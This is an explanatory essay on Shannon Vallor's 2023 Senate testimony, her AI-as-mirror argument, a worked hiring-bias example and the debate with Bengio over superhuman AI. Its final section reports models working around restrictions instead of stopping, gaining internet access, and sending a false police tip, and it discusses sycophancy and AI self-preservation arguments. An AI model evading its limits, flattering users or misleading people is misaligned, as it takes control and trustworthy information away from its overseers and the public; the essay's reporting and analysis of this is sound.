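# Shannon Vallor's Testimony at the Senate "Philosophy of AI" Hearing, November 2023

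## What was the hearing, and what did Vallor submit to it?

On November 8, 2023, the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs held a hearing on the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI). Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, was one of the three witnesses. She told the senators that AI is a new source of social and political power, and that democracies must govern it and know how to. She also said that talk of machines wiser than people is weakening democracies' will to govern AI. She submitted a much longer written statement with three recommendations to Congress.

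The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs opened the hearing at 9:30 a.m. in the Dirksen Senate Office Building. The witness list gives the title as *The Philosophy of AI* (2023), with the subtitle "Learning from History, Shaping Our Future". The committee oversees the Department of Homeland Security and the running of the federal government, including what agencies buy, whom they employ and how they use technology. *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2025), its report on the Congress of 2023 and 2024, records 37 hearings and lists AI among the committee's major activities, along with border security, terrorism and fire safety grants. The committee had considerable say over how government uses AI but less over what companies may sell, which may be why Vallor called her first recommendation most urgent for the public sector.

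The chairman, Gary Peters, a Democrat from Michigan, had already held hearings on AI safety, federal purchasing of AI and training the government's workforce. Peters (2023) explained in *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery* why he was holding another. Lawmakers also had to consider the historical, ethical and philosophical questions, he said, because "piecemeal policy alone" would not be enough. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which brought mass production and with it monopolies, child labor and the weapons of two world wars. But he thought the older machines had mostly added to human strength, while AI bears on the ability to understand ideas and create culture, which he called the foundation of our humanity.

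The hearing took place a little under a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT and nine days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI on October 30. The Senate had already heard a lot about AI's dangers. Peters's committee had taken up the subject in March, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a hearing on "risks and opportunities", and again in September, in *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2023). A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee had questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in May. In July it heard the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, as the witness list in Digital Watch's *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) shows. Vallor (2023), in *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, criticized Altman and Bengio by name, both of whom senators had recently heard in person. She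 did not list the usual risks of AI because, she said, the committee had already heard them.

The other two witnesses were also academics. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that companies mostly use AI to replace workers and watch people, and that automation accounts for more than half of the rise in US inequality. He wanted government to steer the technology toward tools that make people better at their work, such as a system that helps an electrician diagnose a rare fault. Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary, treated AI in *The Philosophy of AI* (2023) as a philosophy of government that could come to rival constitutional law, since it shifts power and shapes what people know while its commitments stay hidden inside a technology. She said that either the law governs AI or AI governs the law, and that only the first is compatible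 with a constitutional democracy.

Nobody on the panel came from an AI company or argued that AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. But Senator Ron Johnson, a Wisconsin Republican, brought up warnings that AI might destroy humanity and asked Vallor about them. She responded by discussing economic inequality and two hundred years of experience in regulating machines.

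### Vallor's background

Vallor came to AI from virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts with the character traits people need to live well, rather than with rules or consequences. In her book *Technology and the Virtues* (2016), she applied it to new technologies. She argued that nobody can foresee what these will do to a society, so rules written in advance won't cover every situation, and people will have to rely on well-trained habits of judgment. She drew on Aristotle and the Confucian and Buddhist traditions to identify those habits.

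Vallor had also worked in the industry as an AI ethicist at Google, though in the testimony she refers only to work in "the tech industry". At Edinburgh she holds the Baillie Gifford Chair in the Ethics of Data and Artificial Intelligence and, at the time of the hearing, directed the Centre for Technomoral Futures. She was co-director of BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), a publicly funded British program that brings arts and humanities researchers together with companies, government and voluntary organizations to put responsible AI practices into use. One of BRAID's partners, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, contributed to her recommendations. Vallor had also advised UK and Scottish government bodies on the public sector's use of AI and data.

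Vallor's time in industry shows in her tone, which is not hostile to AI companies. She describes engineers at conferences who were close to tears over how much they wanted to build responsibly, and she names researchers who did some of the best work on AI ethics while working at large technology companies. She blames political institutions for failing to give companies the right incentives, and compares this to blaming the owner who left a dog off the leash when it chases a child on a bicycle.

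### The written and the oral testimony

Accounts of the testimony tend to blur what Vallor wrote with what she said aloud, and the two differ in ways that matter.

The written testimony runs to 17 pages and 41 notes, in five numbered parts. Vallor sets it up with the image of a Möbius strip, a band with a half twist in it. On one side, people in a democracy need to govern AI together. On the other, AI can undermine their confidence that they are able to govern anything. (A Möbius strip really has only one side, which is presumably her point: follow either problem far enough and you arrive at the other.)

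Vallor's argument about the first of these problems starts from the principle that free people may not justifiably live under powers that determine their basic liberties and opportunities if they have no say over those powers, cannot see and freely endorse them, and cannot hold them to account. She says AI is now such a power and therefore needs legitimation. In a democracy, that comes from people acting jointly through laws and regulation, but also through shared norms, professional standards, organizational policies and, to some extent, market incentives, though "far less than some economists imagine." On her account, this had not happened in the United States, sometimes because the rules did not exist yet, but more often because rules that already applied were going unused or unenforced.

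If the gap is mainly one of enforcement rather than missing law, new statutes from Congress will change little unless they come with staff, money and penalties. Vallor makes this complaint about the executive order, which she otherwise welcomes.

The rest of the document discusses the second problem, using the warnings of earlier writers on technology, and then older dangerous technologies that governments learned to regulate. It then makes three recommendations: assessments of an AI system's effect on fundamental rights before anyone uses it, independent audits, and better ways for people to challenge the harm it does and get redress. The word "mirror" appears only once in this part of the document, in note 24, in the title of a book Vallor had not yet published.

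Each witness at the hearing had about five minutes for an opening statement. In hers, Vallor kept the principle about power from her written testimony almost word for word, along with the history of regulation from steamboats to medical devices and the warnings of two computing pioneers, Joseph Weizenbaum and Norbert Wiener. She cut the reference to Aristotle and her quotations from John Locke and Jean-Jacques Rousseau on rulers who offer safety in exchange for unaccountable power. She also left out her view that many claims of existential risk are "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound", and all three of her recommendations to Congress.

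Cutting the written testimony for delivery also made some of her claims stronger. In the written version she says that, had AI come at a time when commitment to democracy was more secure, she does not think "any of the risks we see today" would be unmanageable. Aloud, this became "none of its risks would be unmanageable". On its face, the spoken version extends an opinion about the AI of 2023 to whatever AI may become, which is much harder to defend. Cutting had a similar effect on her account of Altman's views. The written version cites his 2017 blog post on people as the "biological bootloader" for a higher intelligence (a bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main one), and separately a 2023 podcast in which he said that GPT systems could be made far less biased than any human. At the hearing she combined the two into one suggestion that machines will dwarf us in "wisdom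 and fairness". The written text is the better guide to her exact position.

The written text leaves out some of what Vallor said at the hearing. Peters ran the session loosely. He invited the professors to talk among themselves, told them they could go over time, and asked broad questions, including whether unfettered innovation will solve our problems, what lawmakers were leaving out of the conversation, and what one thing the government should do. Late in the session he asked Vallor for examples of the connection between technology and human values. She answered with the mirror argument, the idea that AI systems trained on human data reproduce the patterns of past human behavior and judgment. She said she had mentioned this earlier, but she had not used the image in her opening. The closest earlier remark was her answer to Senator Laphonza Butler, a California Democrat, about systems that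 carry the patterns of the past into the future. Butler also brought up the three recommendations by asking about the one on liability and redress.

The main source for the spoken part of the hearing is Adkins (2023), *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, a news report with a lightly edited transcript on the site Tech Policy Press. It is very useful but contains some errors. The transcript labels all three spoken openings "written statement" and lists at least one of Hu's answers under Acemoglu's name. The news report presents a passage about an "authoritarian's paradise" from Vallor's written testimony as something she said, but her spoken wording was slightly different.

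Adkins also calls Johnson the committee's ranking member, meaning the senior member of the minority party. The ranking member was Rand Paul of Kentucky, according to the witness list of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. Johnson was the ranking member of the committee's investigations subcommittee, which probably explains the mistake. Paul does not speak in the transcript. Vallor greets him in the first line of her written testimony but does not mention him in the spoken version.

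Peters kept the record open until November 23 for further statements and questions. If senators sent Vallor any questions, the exchange does not seem to be public. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee later printed its March and September hearings as official volumes, but no volume for the November hearing has turned up. The committee's page for the hearing has Peters's statement and the three written testimonies.

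### Her terms

Vallor's testimony centers on self-governance, which she defines as the ability "to reason, think and judge for oneself how best to live". She says that this ability underpins the liberties in the US Constitution. In a democracy, she continues, people must also decide how to live with others whose fates are tied to theirs, so they govern themselves jointly as well as individually. Near the end she adds that self-governance includes "the desire and will" to do it. In this sense, a population could keep every legal right to govern itself and still lose self-governance if it no longer cared to use those rights.

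Vallor never formally defines human agency. She usually writes "moral and political agency", and her meaning has to be inferred from how she uses the phrase. She says AI leaders do not claim that their systems can take responsibility for their own actions, and the passage she takes from Wiener is about people who try to hand their responsibility to a machine. So by agency she seems to mean people's ability and will to make decisions and to answer for them afterwards. A machine's output can determine what happens to someone without the machine being answerable for it. In her replies to Peters, she insists that letting a computer determine an outcome is itself a human decision, whether or not anyone notices making it.

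Practical wisdom is an older idea. The term translates Aristotle's *phronesis*, the skill of judging well what to do in a particular situation. Aristotle distinguished it from scientific knowledge, which concerns what is always true, and from craft, which concerns making things. People acquire it through experience, and no rulebook can replace it because somebody still has to see which rule fits the case. For example, a benefits officer uses it to recognize that a family's missing form is a mistake rather than a sign of fraud. Aristotle considered it a virtue for statesmen as well as private individuals, and Vallor emphasizes its political role. She calls it a political tool that democratic peoples can use to make better futures. She also calls it a capacity unique to humans, but does not argue for that claim in the testimony.

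Vallor uses "AI" more narrowly than usual, to mean only systems that affect people's basic liberties and "opportunities to flourish", either because they greatly amplify the power of certain people and institutions or because they create new powers over us. She points out that AI is many technologies, and plenty of them don't affect our fundamental liberties, so governing "AI as a whole" makes no sense. Her definition plainly covers software that scores job applicants, flags benefit claims as fraud or advises on bail, but not a program that sharpens holiday photographs.

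How firm the line is depends on how broadly one defines flourishing. In the last pages, Vallor worries about apps that invent plots for children's stories and chatbots that summarize lectures, though neither takes away anyone's legal rights. These examples belong in the testimony only if forming one's own thoughts counts among the basic opportunities, which she clearly believes. Her spoken opening included none of this clarification. The closest she came at the hearing was near the end, when Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former programmer, asked when accuracy should matter more than efficiency. Vallor said it depends on the use. Accuracy comes first when a decision is irreversible and a life depends on it, she said, and efficiency may matter more when the task is to cut waste.

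## What did she mean by calling AI a mirror?

Peters asked for concrete examples of the connection between technology and human values. Vallor responded with an argument that included almost no examples and fills two dense paragraphs in the transcript Adkins published.

Vallor said that no technology is neutral, because each one reflects what people at a particular time and place thought was worth doing or building. A steamboat, for example, reflects a wish to get cotton and passengers upriver quickly. AI systems that learn from human data also reflect how great numbers of people have behaved and judged in the past, most of whom had no idea they were contributing to a machine. Vallor then said that people increasingly look to these systems to tell them what they value, and even to "instruct" them. But the patterns in these systems contain old prejudices and priorities, which end up guiding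 new choices. She called this a "very perverse relationship between technology and values". People ought to use their values to decide which tools to build, rather than ask a tool what their values are.

The opening claim is close to a truism, and the one about human data describes machine learning accurately. Her claim that people look to AI to learn what they value is the weakest, and she gave the senators no evidence for it. It fits somebody who asks a chatbot whether to forgive a friend, but not a benefits agency where officials act on the fraud software's score without ever asking it about values. The agency still repeats old priorities, whether or not anybody there takes the score for moral guidance. So Vallor was making two arguments, one about individuals who mistake a record of past conduct for advice, and one about institutions that automate the record. The argument about institutions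 requires far fewer assumptions about psychology.

She also complained that the reflected values are old and leave out much of "the human family". Newer data about more people would reduce both problems. But people would still have to decide what to value, because even a complete and current record of human conduct would include a great deal that they regret.

### How a model carries the past forward

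Vallor had given Butler a more concrete version earlier in the hearing. She said a researcher in her field had described AI as "conservative", in the nonpolitical sense that it conserves patterns from the past and pushes them into the present and future. The transcript gives the name as "Abe Bahana", but she meant Abeba Birhane, whom she credits with the same idea in her inaugural lecture at Edinburgh, *In a Mirror, Dimly*.

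Birhane's own version, in her doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), is more sweeping. She calls predictive models "inherently conservative" because they use historical data, and she thinks this does most harm when institutions turn the prediction into a decision. For instance, if police go where software predicts crime, they record more crime there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. In her view, high accuracy doesn't answer this objection, because a model can score well by measuring how closely people fit a stereotype. One of her examples is a hiring tool that Amazon trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and dropped after finding that it discriminated against women.

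An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose a firm has had 1,000 applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, with 500 well-qualified applicants in each group. Managers hired only qualified people but favored group A, hiring 300 of its qualified applicants and only 150 of group B's. The firm trains a model on its hiring records to predict whom the managers would hire. Group membership isn't included in the data, but the model still learns the difference from details that go with it, such as the name of a school or a sports club. It gives qualified applicants from group A a 60 percent chance of being hired and those from group B a 30 percent chance. These predictions match the managers' past decisions exactly, so the model would score very well when tested against the old records.

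The next year, a similar group of 2,000 people applies for 450 jobs. If the firm hands out jobs in proportion to the scores, it again hires 300 people from A and 150 from B. The gap stays the same, but the firm now has twice as many files that seem to justify it. Most employers would instead rank the applicants and hire from the top, so all 450 jobs would go to group A without a manager looking at an application. When the firm adds that year to its files and retrains, the hiring rate for qualified applicants in the combined record is 75 percent for A and 15 percent for B. The gap has grown from two to one to five to one.

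| How the firm fills 450 jobs (invented numbers) | Hired from A | Hired from B |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' old decisions | 300 | 150 |
| Model of those decisions, jobs in proportion to score | 300 | 150 |
| Same model, highest scores first | 450 | 0 |
| Model of job performance, or of corrected files | 225 | 225 |

One way to get the equal split is to train the model on who did the job well instead of whom the managers chose. Suppose 240 of the 300 people from A did well, and 120 of the 150 from B. That is 80 percent in both groups, so qualified applicants all get the same score and, if the firm breaks ties by lot, about 225 jobs go to each group. This only works if the performance ratings are fair. If the same managers wrote them with the same preferences, the gap comes back. The firm also has to make the change before it stops hiring from B, because after that it collects no new evidence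 about how people from B perform.

Or the firm could correct the old files by weighting them differently. Of the 1,000 qualified applicants, 450 got jobs, which is 45 percent. If the firm counts each hire from B as 1.5 hires and each hire from A as 0.75, and adjusts the rejections to match, both groups have a hiring rate of 45 percent and the model has no gap between them to learn.

So "inherently" is too strong. How conservative a model is depends on what its developers build it to predict and on how people use its predictions. Hardt and Kim (2022), in *Is Your Model Predicting the Past?*, treat it as a matter of degree and propose statistical tests, called backward baselines, for how far a model merely repeats patterns older than the people it is applied to. An auditor can run such a test on a closed system using only its predictions and some background facts about those people. But neither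 of the firm's repairs came from the data. Somebody had to decide that the old gap was wrong, so Vallor's point holds in a narrower form. She allowed for such repairs herself when she told Butler that AI can also help people find and reduce harmful biases.

The invented numbers leave out an effect that Acemoglu described when Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked him about AI in hiring. If a model favors applicants with a four-year degree for work that doesn't need one, Acemoglu said, then the more people it rejects, the more everyone accepts that an electrician should have gone to college. The old pattern changes what people think is reasonable, which is the point Vallor was trying to make to Peters.

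### Where the aims come from

After Vallor's answer about the mirror, Acemoglu warned that democracies might be tempted to follow China in using AI for surveillance. Vallor added that AI can warp human values by making people "increasingly resigned to control and efficiency", until they value these more than the liberties and considerations of justice written into the Constitution and international law.

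This process differs from mirroring because it doesn't require training data that favor control. People who live with face-recognition cameras get used to what the cameras make easy, and after a while doing without them seems careless. That could happen even if the system's data were perfectly fair, so better data wouldn't fix it.

Vallor had contrasted innovation with progress earlier, when Peters asked whether unfettered innovation would solve everyone's problems. She observed that people who promise this nearly always say "innovation" and almost never "progress". By progress she meant measurable improvements, such as longer lives, fewer infant deaths, wider literacy and better protection of rights. For something to count as an innovation, she said, a company need only invent a market for it, often by changing social infrastructure so that people can't opt out. As evidence that advances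 in technology were no longer reliably bringing progress, she told the senators that the United States had the most advanced technology in the world but had begun to decline on many of these measures.

That evidence is weak. US life expectancy did fall in 2020 and 2021, but mostly because of Covid and drug overdoses, and it has risen since. The distinction is still useful, and a remark she quoted from the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset connects it to the mirror. He wrote in 1939 that technology helps to carry out the human project but "does not draw up that project". If the aims have to come from people, they can consult a record of what people aimed at before, but they still have to choose for themselves.

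### What the book adds

Vallor's book, which she had announced in a note to her written testimony, came out in June 2024, seven months after the hearing. In her lecture about it, she compares the trained model to a mirror's glass, data to the light, and the model's answers to the image. Unlike in an ordinary mirror, the light also polishes the glass, so it reflects better as more data fall on it. She says the comparison suits systems that learn from large amounts of human data, especially chatbots, and fits other kinds of AI less well.

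Vallor (2024) says much more in *The AI Mirror* than she told the senators about whose lives the data leave out. Most of the cultural data overrepresent English and young, white, male people in the Northern Hemisphere. Smith and Bakiner (2025), in a review also titled *The AI Mirror*, describe her worry that people take what they see in AI for an objective picture when it may show the experience of a limited group. Vallor adds that if AI becomes the main way people see themselves, whatever it misses "will sink further into invisibility". This goes beyond the usual complaint about bias, because a biased hiring model treats some applicants unfairly but still has records of them, while Vallor is also concerned about people the data leave out.

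The book also describes two figures who use mirrors, Narcissus and Prudentia. In Ovid's poem, Narcissus falls in love with his reflection in a pool and cannot leave it. Prudentia, the Roman figure of practical wisdom, uses a mirror to look behind her for what she can learn from the past, and to examine herself. Vallor wants people to use AI the way Prudentia uses her mirror.

Vallor also uses the mirror metaphor to argue that AI cannot understand. "A reflection of a mind is not a mind," she says in the lecture. In the book she argues that models have no lived experience and so no grasp of what their data are about. They can produce text in the form of reasons, but she denies that they reason. She places AI outside the "space of reasons", a phrase she borrows from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars for the shared activity in which people justify what they say to one another.

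### What the reviewers made of it

Story (2024), in *Review of The AI Mirror*, thinks Vallor neglects what mirrors are good for. Societies have many ways of looking at themselves, such as rituals, oral traditions, histories and memoirs, and each shows something the others miss. A memoir conveys what people thought and felt, while a chronicle gives only events. Story wanted Vallor to say what AI shows best. Story acknowledges that Vallor says AI can reveal injustices people would otherwise overlook, so the complaint is that Vallor gives such benefits too little attention. The complaint is fair, because a statistical model can establish that managers hired qualified people from one group at twice the rate of the other, which no rejected applicant's memoir could do.

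The mirror analogy doesn't support everything Vallor uses it to argue, a doubt Smith and Bakiner expect some readers to have. An ordinary mirror shows only what is in front of it now. Vallor needs hers to show the past, leave people out, captivate the viewer and lack a mind, and in the lecture she has to switch from a bathroom mirror to a rear-view mirror and then to the mirror of a space telescope, which gathers old light. Each version illustrates a point that needs its own evidence. A reader can accept that hiring models repeat old decisions and still doubt what she says about minds. Smith and Bakiner defend the image as a way to help people frame the ethical problems and put them in order, which seems about right.

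They also find little in the book about governance, though they warn against asking too much of one book. Lee (2025), in *Jaehoon Lee reviews The AI Mirror*, considers the claim that AI faces backward Vallor's most original, but also finds the book lacking in concrete proposals for institutions and design. The best reply is that Vallor had already made three specific recommendations to Congress. The reviewer in Comment's *Seeing AI Seeing Ourselves* raises the more awkward objection that Vallor distinguishes learning from experience from repeating it, but never says how to tell which a person is doing.

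The hiring example suggests that a manager learns from the record by asking why the 300 and the 150 differ and checking both numbers against how people did in the job. Ranking the applicants by score and starting at the top repeats the record instead.

Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, disputes the claim about understanding. He considers language models highly intelligent and compares them to living organisms, which also adjust to feedback and which evolved without a designer. On this view, the fact that nobody can follow a machine's workings is no objection to it. Hudson says that whether AI can enter the space of reasons depends on what people build it for. He cites ELIZA, the chatbot Weizenbaum described in 1966, which gave people an intense feeling of being heard and understood, and asks what more anyone could require.

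ELIZA mostly matched keywords and turned people's statements back into questions, and how easily it fooled people was one reason Weizenbaum became a critic of computing. Hudson has a stronger argument in Sellars's own test, the ability to justify what one says, because language models do produce justifications. Vallor answers that a model asked to explain itself makes up a plausible route to its answer, which may have little to do with how it got there. People do this too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, sides with Hudson: according to Nautilus' *AI Is the Black Mirror*, he thinks language models develop some sense of what words mean. The testimony depends little on who is right, because a hiring model repeats the managers' preferences whether or not it understands them.

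Hudson also treats old and biased data as a practical problem that developers are already working on, because they want more and better material. He cites OpenAI's deals with Time, the Financial Times, Le Monde and the owners of Business Insider and of several Spanish titles. Those deals make the data more current, but they will do little for the people it leaves out, who generally get little coverage in the Financial Times either.

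### The mirror and the AI of 2026

Chatbots no longer simply reflect the text they learned from, if they ever did. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, then train it to behave in ways they prefer, using ratings of its answers and written principles for a good answer. In her written testimony, Vallor said that GPT models relentlessly amplify unfair bias, and suggested that people could become fairer and GPT could follow. But the second stage of training lets developers push a model away from the prejudices in its data without waiting for people to change. The results can be clumsy. In the lecture, Vallor mentions a Google system that overcorrected and produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis.

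Her most general statement, that every technology reflects what its makers thought worth doing, fits these models better than her statement about past behavior. A chatbot's tone and what it will or won't do now depend a good deal on deliberate choices by a few companies. That gives people a different reason to worry, closer to her principle about power that nobody can see or hold to account. Software that scores job applicants or benefit claims often has no such second stage, so the argument she gave Butler applies to it unchanged.

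The second round of training has also made it easy to confuse reflecting the user with reflecting patterns in the training text. Fernandez (2025), in *Book Review*, supports the Narcissus comparison by pointing out that chatbots tend to apologize and give way when a user insists they are wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy, and often measure it by having a user object to a correct answer and counting how often the model abandons it. A sycophantic model echoes its user, and may abandon what most of its training text supports to do so. Two users with opposite opinions can therefore get opposite answers, whereas the mirror Vallor described to Peters would show both the same old patterns. Fernandez recognizes the difference, and notes that language models reflect society far more widely than a vanity mirror does, which lets users look beyond themselves. Studies of sycophancy are therefore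 poor evidence for Vallor's argument about inherited prejudice, and a developer could eliminate a model's sycophancy without changing its biases.

Results in mathematics challenge the mirror image more strongly. In the lecture, Vallor says AI can only mirror "the shapes of the thoughts we've already had". She had asked a GPT model what kinds of stories nobody had written yet, and got variations on familiar themes. She argues that the randomness developers build in does not help, because it only draws more widely on the same past. In May 2025, however, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve programs, had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (square grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that follows from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. AlphaEvolve could not have copied the new method from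 its training data, because nobody had found it before. In 2026, AI models went further and proved open mathematical conjectures.

"Only mirrors" is false as a general claim about what AI can produce. Even if the models recombined known techniques, mathematicians do that too, and nobody concludes that mathematicians are only looking backward.

This doesn't affect the claim about copied values. People had posed the problems, and a program can check whether 48 multiplications give the right answer, whatever anyone believed before, but no program can check in that way whether a hiring gap is fair. The firm in the example could buy the most inventive model available, use it to predict the same managers' decisions from the same 2,000 files, and still hire nobody from group B.

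## How could AI weaken self-governance without taking over?

Vallor thought AI could damage democracy without any machine seizing power, if people stopped believing they were fit to make important decisions themselves. In her written testimony, Vallor separates this from the usual worry about fake videos and echo chambers, which she says other researchers have already studied well. She doesn't number the steps of her argument, but they run roughly as follows:

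1. Democracy depends on citizens trusting that they can reason and decide together.
2. That trust is already low, and AI is not the reason.
3. AI leaders call their systems "superhuman", or say they soon will be, and mean by this that the systems outperform people at tasks.
4. A machine can meet that standard without a conscience, a sense of justice or the ability to take responsibility, so these human abilities start to look dispensable.
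5. People who have given up on their neighbors' judgment let machines make the important decisions.
6. Whoever controls the machines gains power that nobody can hold to account.

As evidence of low trust, Vallor cites surveys of young people, who blame elected leaders for serving donors and lobbyists. More recent American figures look just as bad. AP-NORC (2026), a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, found that only 10 percent of adults think policymakers always or often base decisions on facts. But between 2024 and 2026, as the White House changed hands, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 percent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 percent. Much of this is distrust of the other party in office, and voters who think the government is lying may be more eager to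 vote it out. Vallor's argument depends on a deeper doubt about whether citizens can decide anything well.

### The older warnings

Vallor drew parts of her argument from earlier writers. Weizenbaum observed in 1976 that people had begun to rely on autonomous machines just when they had stopped trusting their own autonomy, which supports her view that AI worsens a loss of confidence it didn't start. Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, predicted in 1954 that efficiency would become the highest value, so anyone who insisted on deciding for himself would look like a fault in the system. Wiener warned, also in 1954, that people who hand a decision to a machine remain responsible for it, and that this responsibility comes back to them later in a worse form.

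The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote that "we need wisdom most when we believe in it least". Vallor applies this to AI as well as to the nuclear and environmental dangers that worried him. The political theorist Langdon Winner observed in 1986 that people had come to treat values as private tastes. If values are only private tastes, citizens have nothing to argue about in public, and politics becomes a matter of adding up preferences, which a computer can do faster than a parliament. In Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, which Vallor also cites, a computer called Multivac works out the result of an American election after questioning a single voter.

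These writers explain how confidence might decline, but they don't show that machines have caused it to decline. The number of democracies rose sharply between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, while computers spread into almost every office.

### The quarrel over "superhuman"

Vallor's main examples of talk that devalues people come from Altman and Bengio, and she gets both partly wrong. She writes that Altman had "expressed confidence" that humans are merely the biological bootloader for an intelligence that will exceed ours even in wisdom. Altman's 2017 post, *The Merge*, does not mention wisdom, and it presents the bootloader outcome as one of two possibilities. People could be the bootloader and then fade away, or they could work out how to merge with the machines, which he called "probably our best-case scenario".

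Altman did write that superhuman AI was going to happen unless people destroyed themselves first, and that the process "probably cannot be stopped". That fatalism would have supported Vallor's argument better than the line she chose. But in the same post he also complained that phones "control us and tell us what to do when", said he had become addicted to the internet, and asked for worldwide coordination, all of which would fit in her testimony. By July 2026, The Nation (2026) was contrasting the post with his newer statement that he wanted tools to "augment and elevate people".

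Vallor also writes that Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, says we may already have superhuman AI. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June 2023, Bengio defines an AI as superhuman if it "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks", but says that existing systems are not superhuman. He gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for superhuman intelligence. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, Bengio (2023) also told senators that many leading researchers had revised their forecasts of human-level AI, which they once thought was decades or even centuries away.

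Bengio defined the word by tasks because he wanted to estimate danger. He asked readers to give probabilities for four statements, assuming that society and regulation don't change in any relevant way. The first (A) is that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. The others assume that this has happened: someone deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic (B), someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, with goals people never intended (C), and existing defenses protect us anyway (D). The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

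P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

The part in square brackets is the chance of B or C or both, if the two are independent. With invented values of 50 percent for A, 10 for B, 20 for C and 50 for D, the result is 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 7 percent. The calculation leaves out conscience because a machine doesn't need one to be dangerous. Bengio points out that even a virus could destroy humanity.

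The formula is compatible with Vallor's politics, since it estimates what happens if people fail to act. Bengio also rejects the idea that people must choose between addressing present and future harms. He compares this to climate change, where present droughts don't lead people to ignore future sea levels. He wants audits and oversight that would help with both kinds of harm, and says that protecting democracy is necessary to reduce existential risk. He and Vallor have fairly similar views on what governments should do.

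Vallor and Bengio had argued about the word "superhuman" in person two months before the hearing. In her May 2024 essay *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor describes asking Bengio at a conference how a system without empathy or moral intelligence becomes superhuman merely by solving problems faster. He interrupted, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" Later in the session, she writes, he returned to her question and seemed to want common ground.

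In the essay, Vallor says "superhuman" means human to a greater degree. Superman loves, grieves and doubts more intensely than other people, whereas nobody calls an airplane superhuman for being fast. She also criticizes OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", for leaving out everything that has no market price, such as playing with one's child. She calls the definition a bait-and-switch because researchers used to aim for a machine equivalent to a human mind.

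But the physicist Mark Gubrud, who used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, said that such systems need not be conscious. OpenAI's definition also has the merit that people can roughly test it, though the company has an obvious reason to like it because it hopes to sell the work.

Bengio's later *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* answers much of Vallor's objection without naming her. He concedes that AI lacks "true" intelligence if that means human-like intelligence, but he says catastrophic risk should be judged by what the AI can achieve. He counts an AI as AGI if it performs as well as a human expert on basically any cognitive task, including tasks no one would pay for.

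Bengio could drop the word "superhuman" without losing anything, which supports Vallor's case. But people who hear the word won't necessarily think less of human judgment. A machine that can do almost everything except take responsibility might persuade them that they must keep responsibility themselves. Vallor hopes for something similar in her essay. She cites the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who saw people rediscover cooking after the microwave arrived, and suggests that AI could revive respect for human abilities in the same way.

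### Existential risk and the record of 2026

Vallor dismissed many claims of existential risk as exaggerated and unscientific, but she said she would not use her testimony to argue against "doomerism", because some of AI's risks are grave and people might use it in ways that weaken their ability to manage climate, nuclear and biological dangers. She also thought Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was wrong to see no grave threat. If AI does threaten humanity's existence, she said, the worst response is to believe that nobody can govern it. This advice doesn't depend on her low estimate of the risk, so Bengio could accept it.

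She is more dismissive in her book, where, as Smith and Bakiner report, she calls the actual threat from AGI "negligible". Story adds that she traces fears of an AI takeover to colonial anxieties about domination, and sees no reason why an AGI would want to dominate anyone. Bengio argues that an AI pursuing almost any goal would benefit from staying switched on and gaining more control, because both help it reach the goal, so it wouldn't need a built-in urge to dominate. The psychology of people who fear a takeover can't settle whether that reasoning is right.

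The word "negligible" has become very hard to defend. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts at choosing experiments on eight AI research tasks. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Together with the mathematical proofs of 2026, this result gives AI a good claim to be superhuman by Bengio's definition, about two years before the early end of his range.

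The laboratories have also had trouble controlling their models. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access.

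None of this was close to a catastrophe, and the probability of human extinction is still guesswork. But capable systems do get around limits their makers set, even at the richest laboratories, so anyone who called that part of the worry unscientific in 2023 should retract that claim.

Vallor's complaint about accountability still holds. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site on unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to press reports. OpenAI itself decided when to stop and restart. It now says it can halt a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, which supports Vallor's view that people can control these systems, but OpenAI's own employees give that order.

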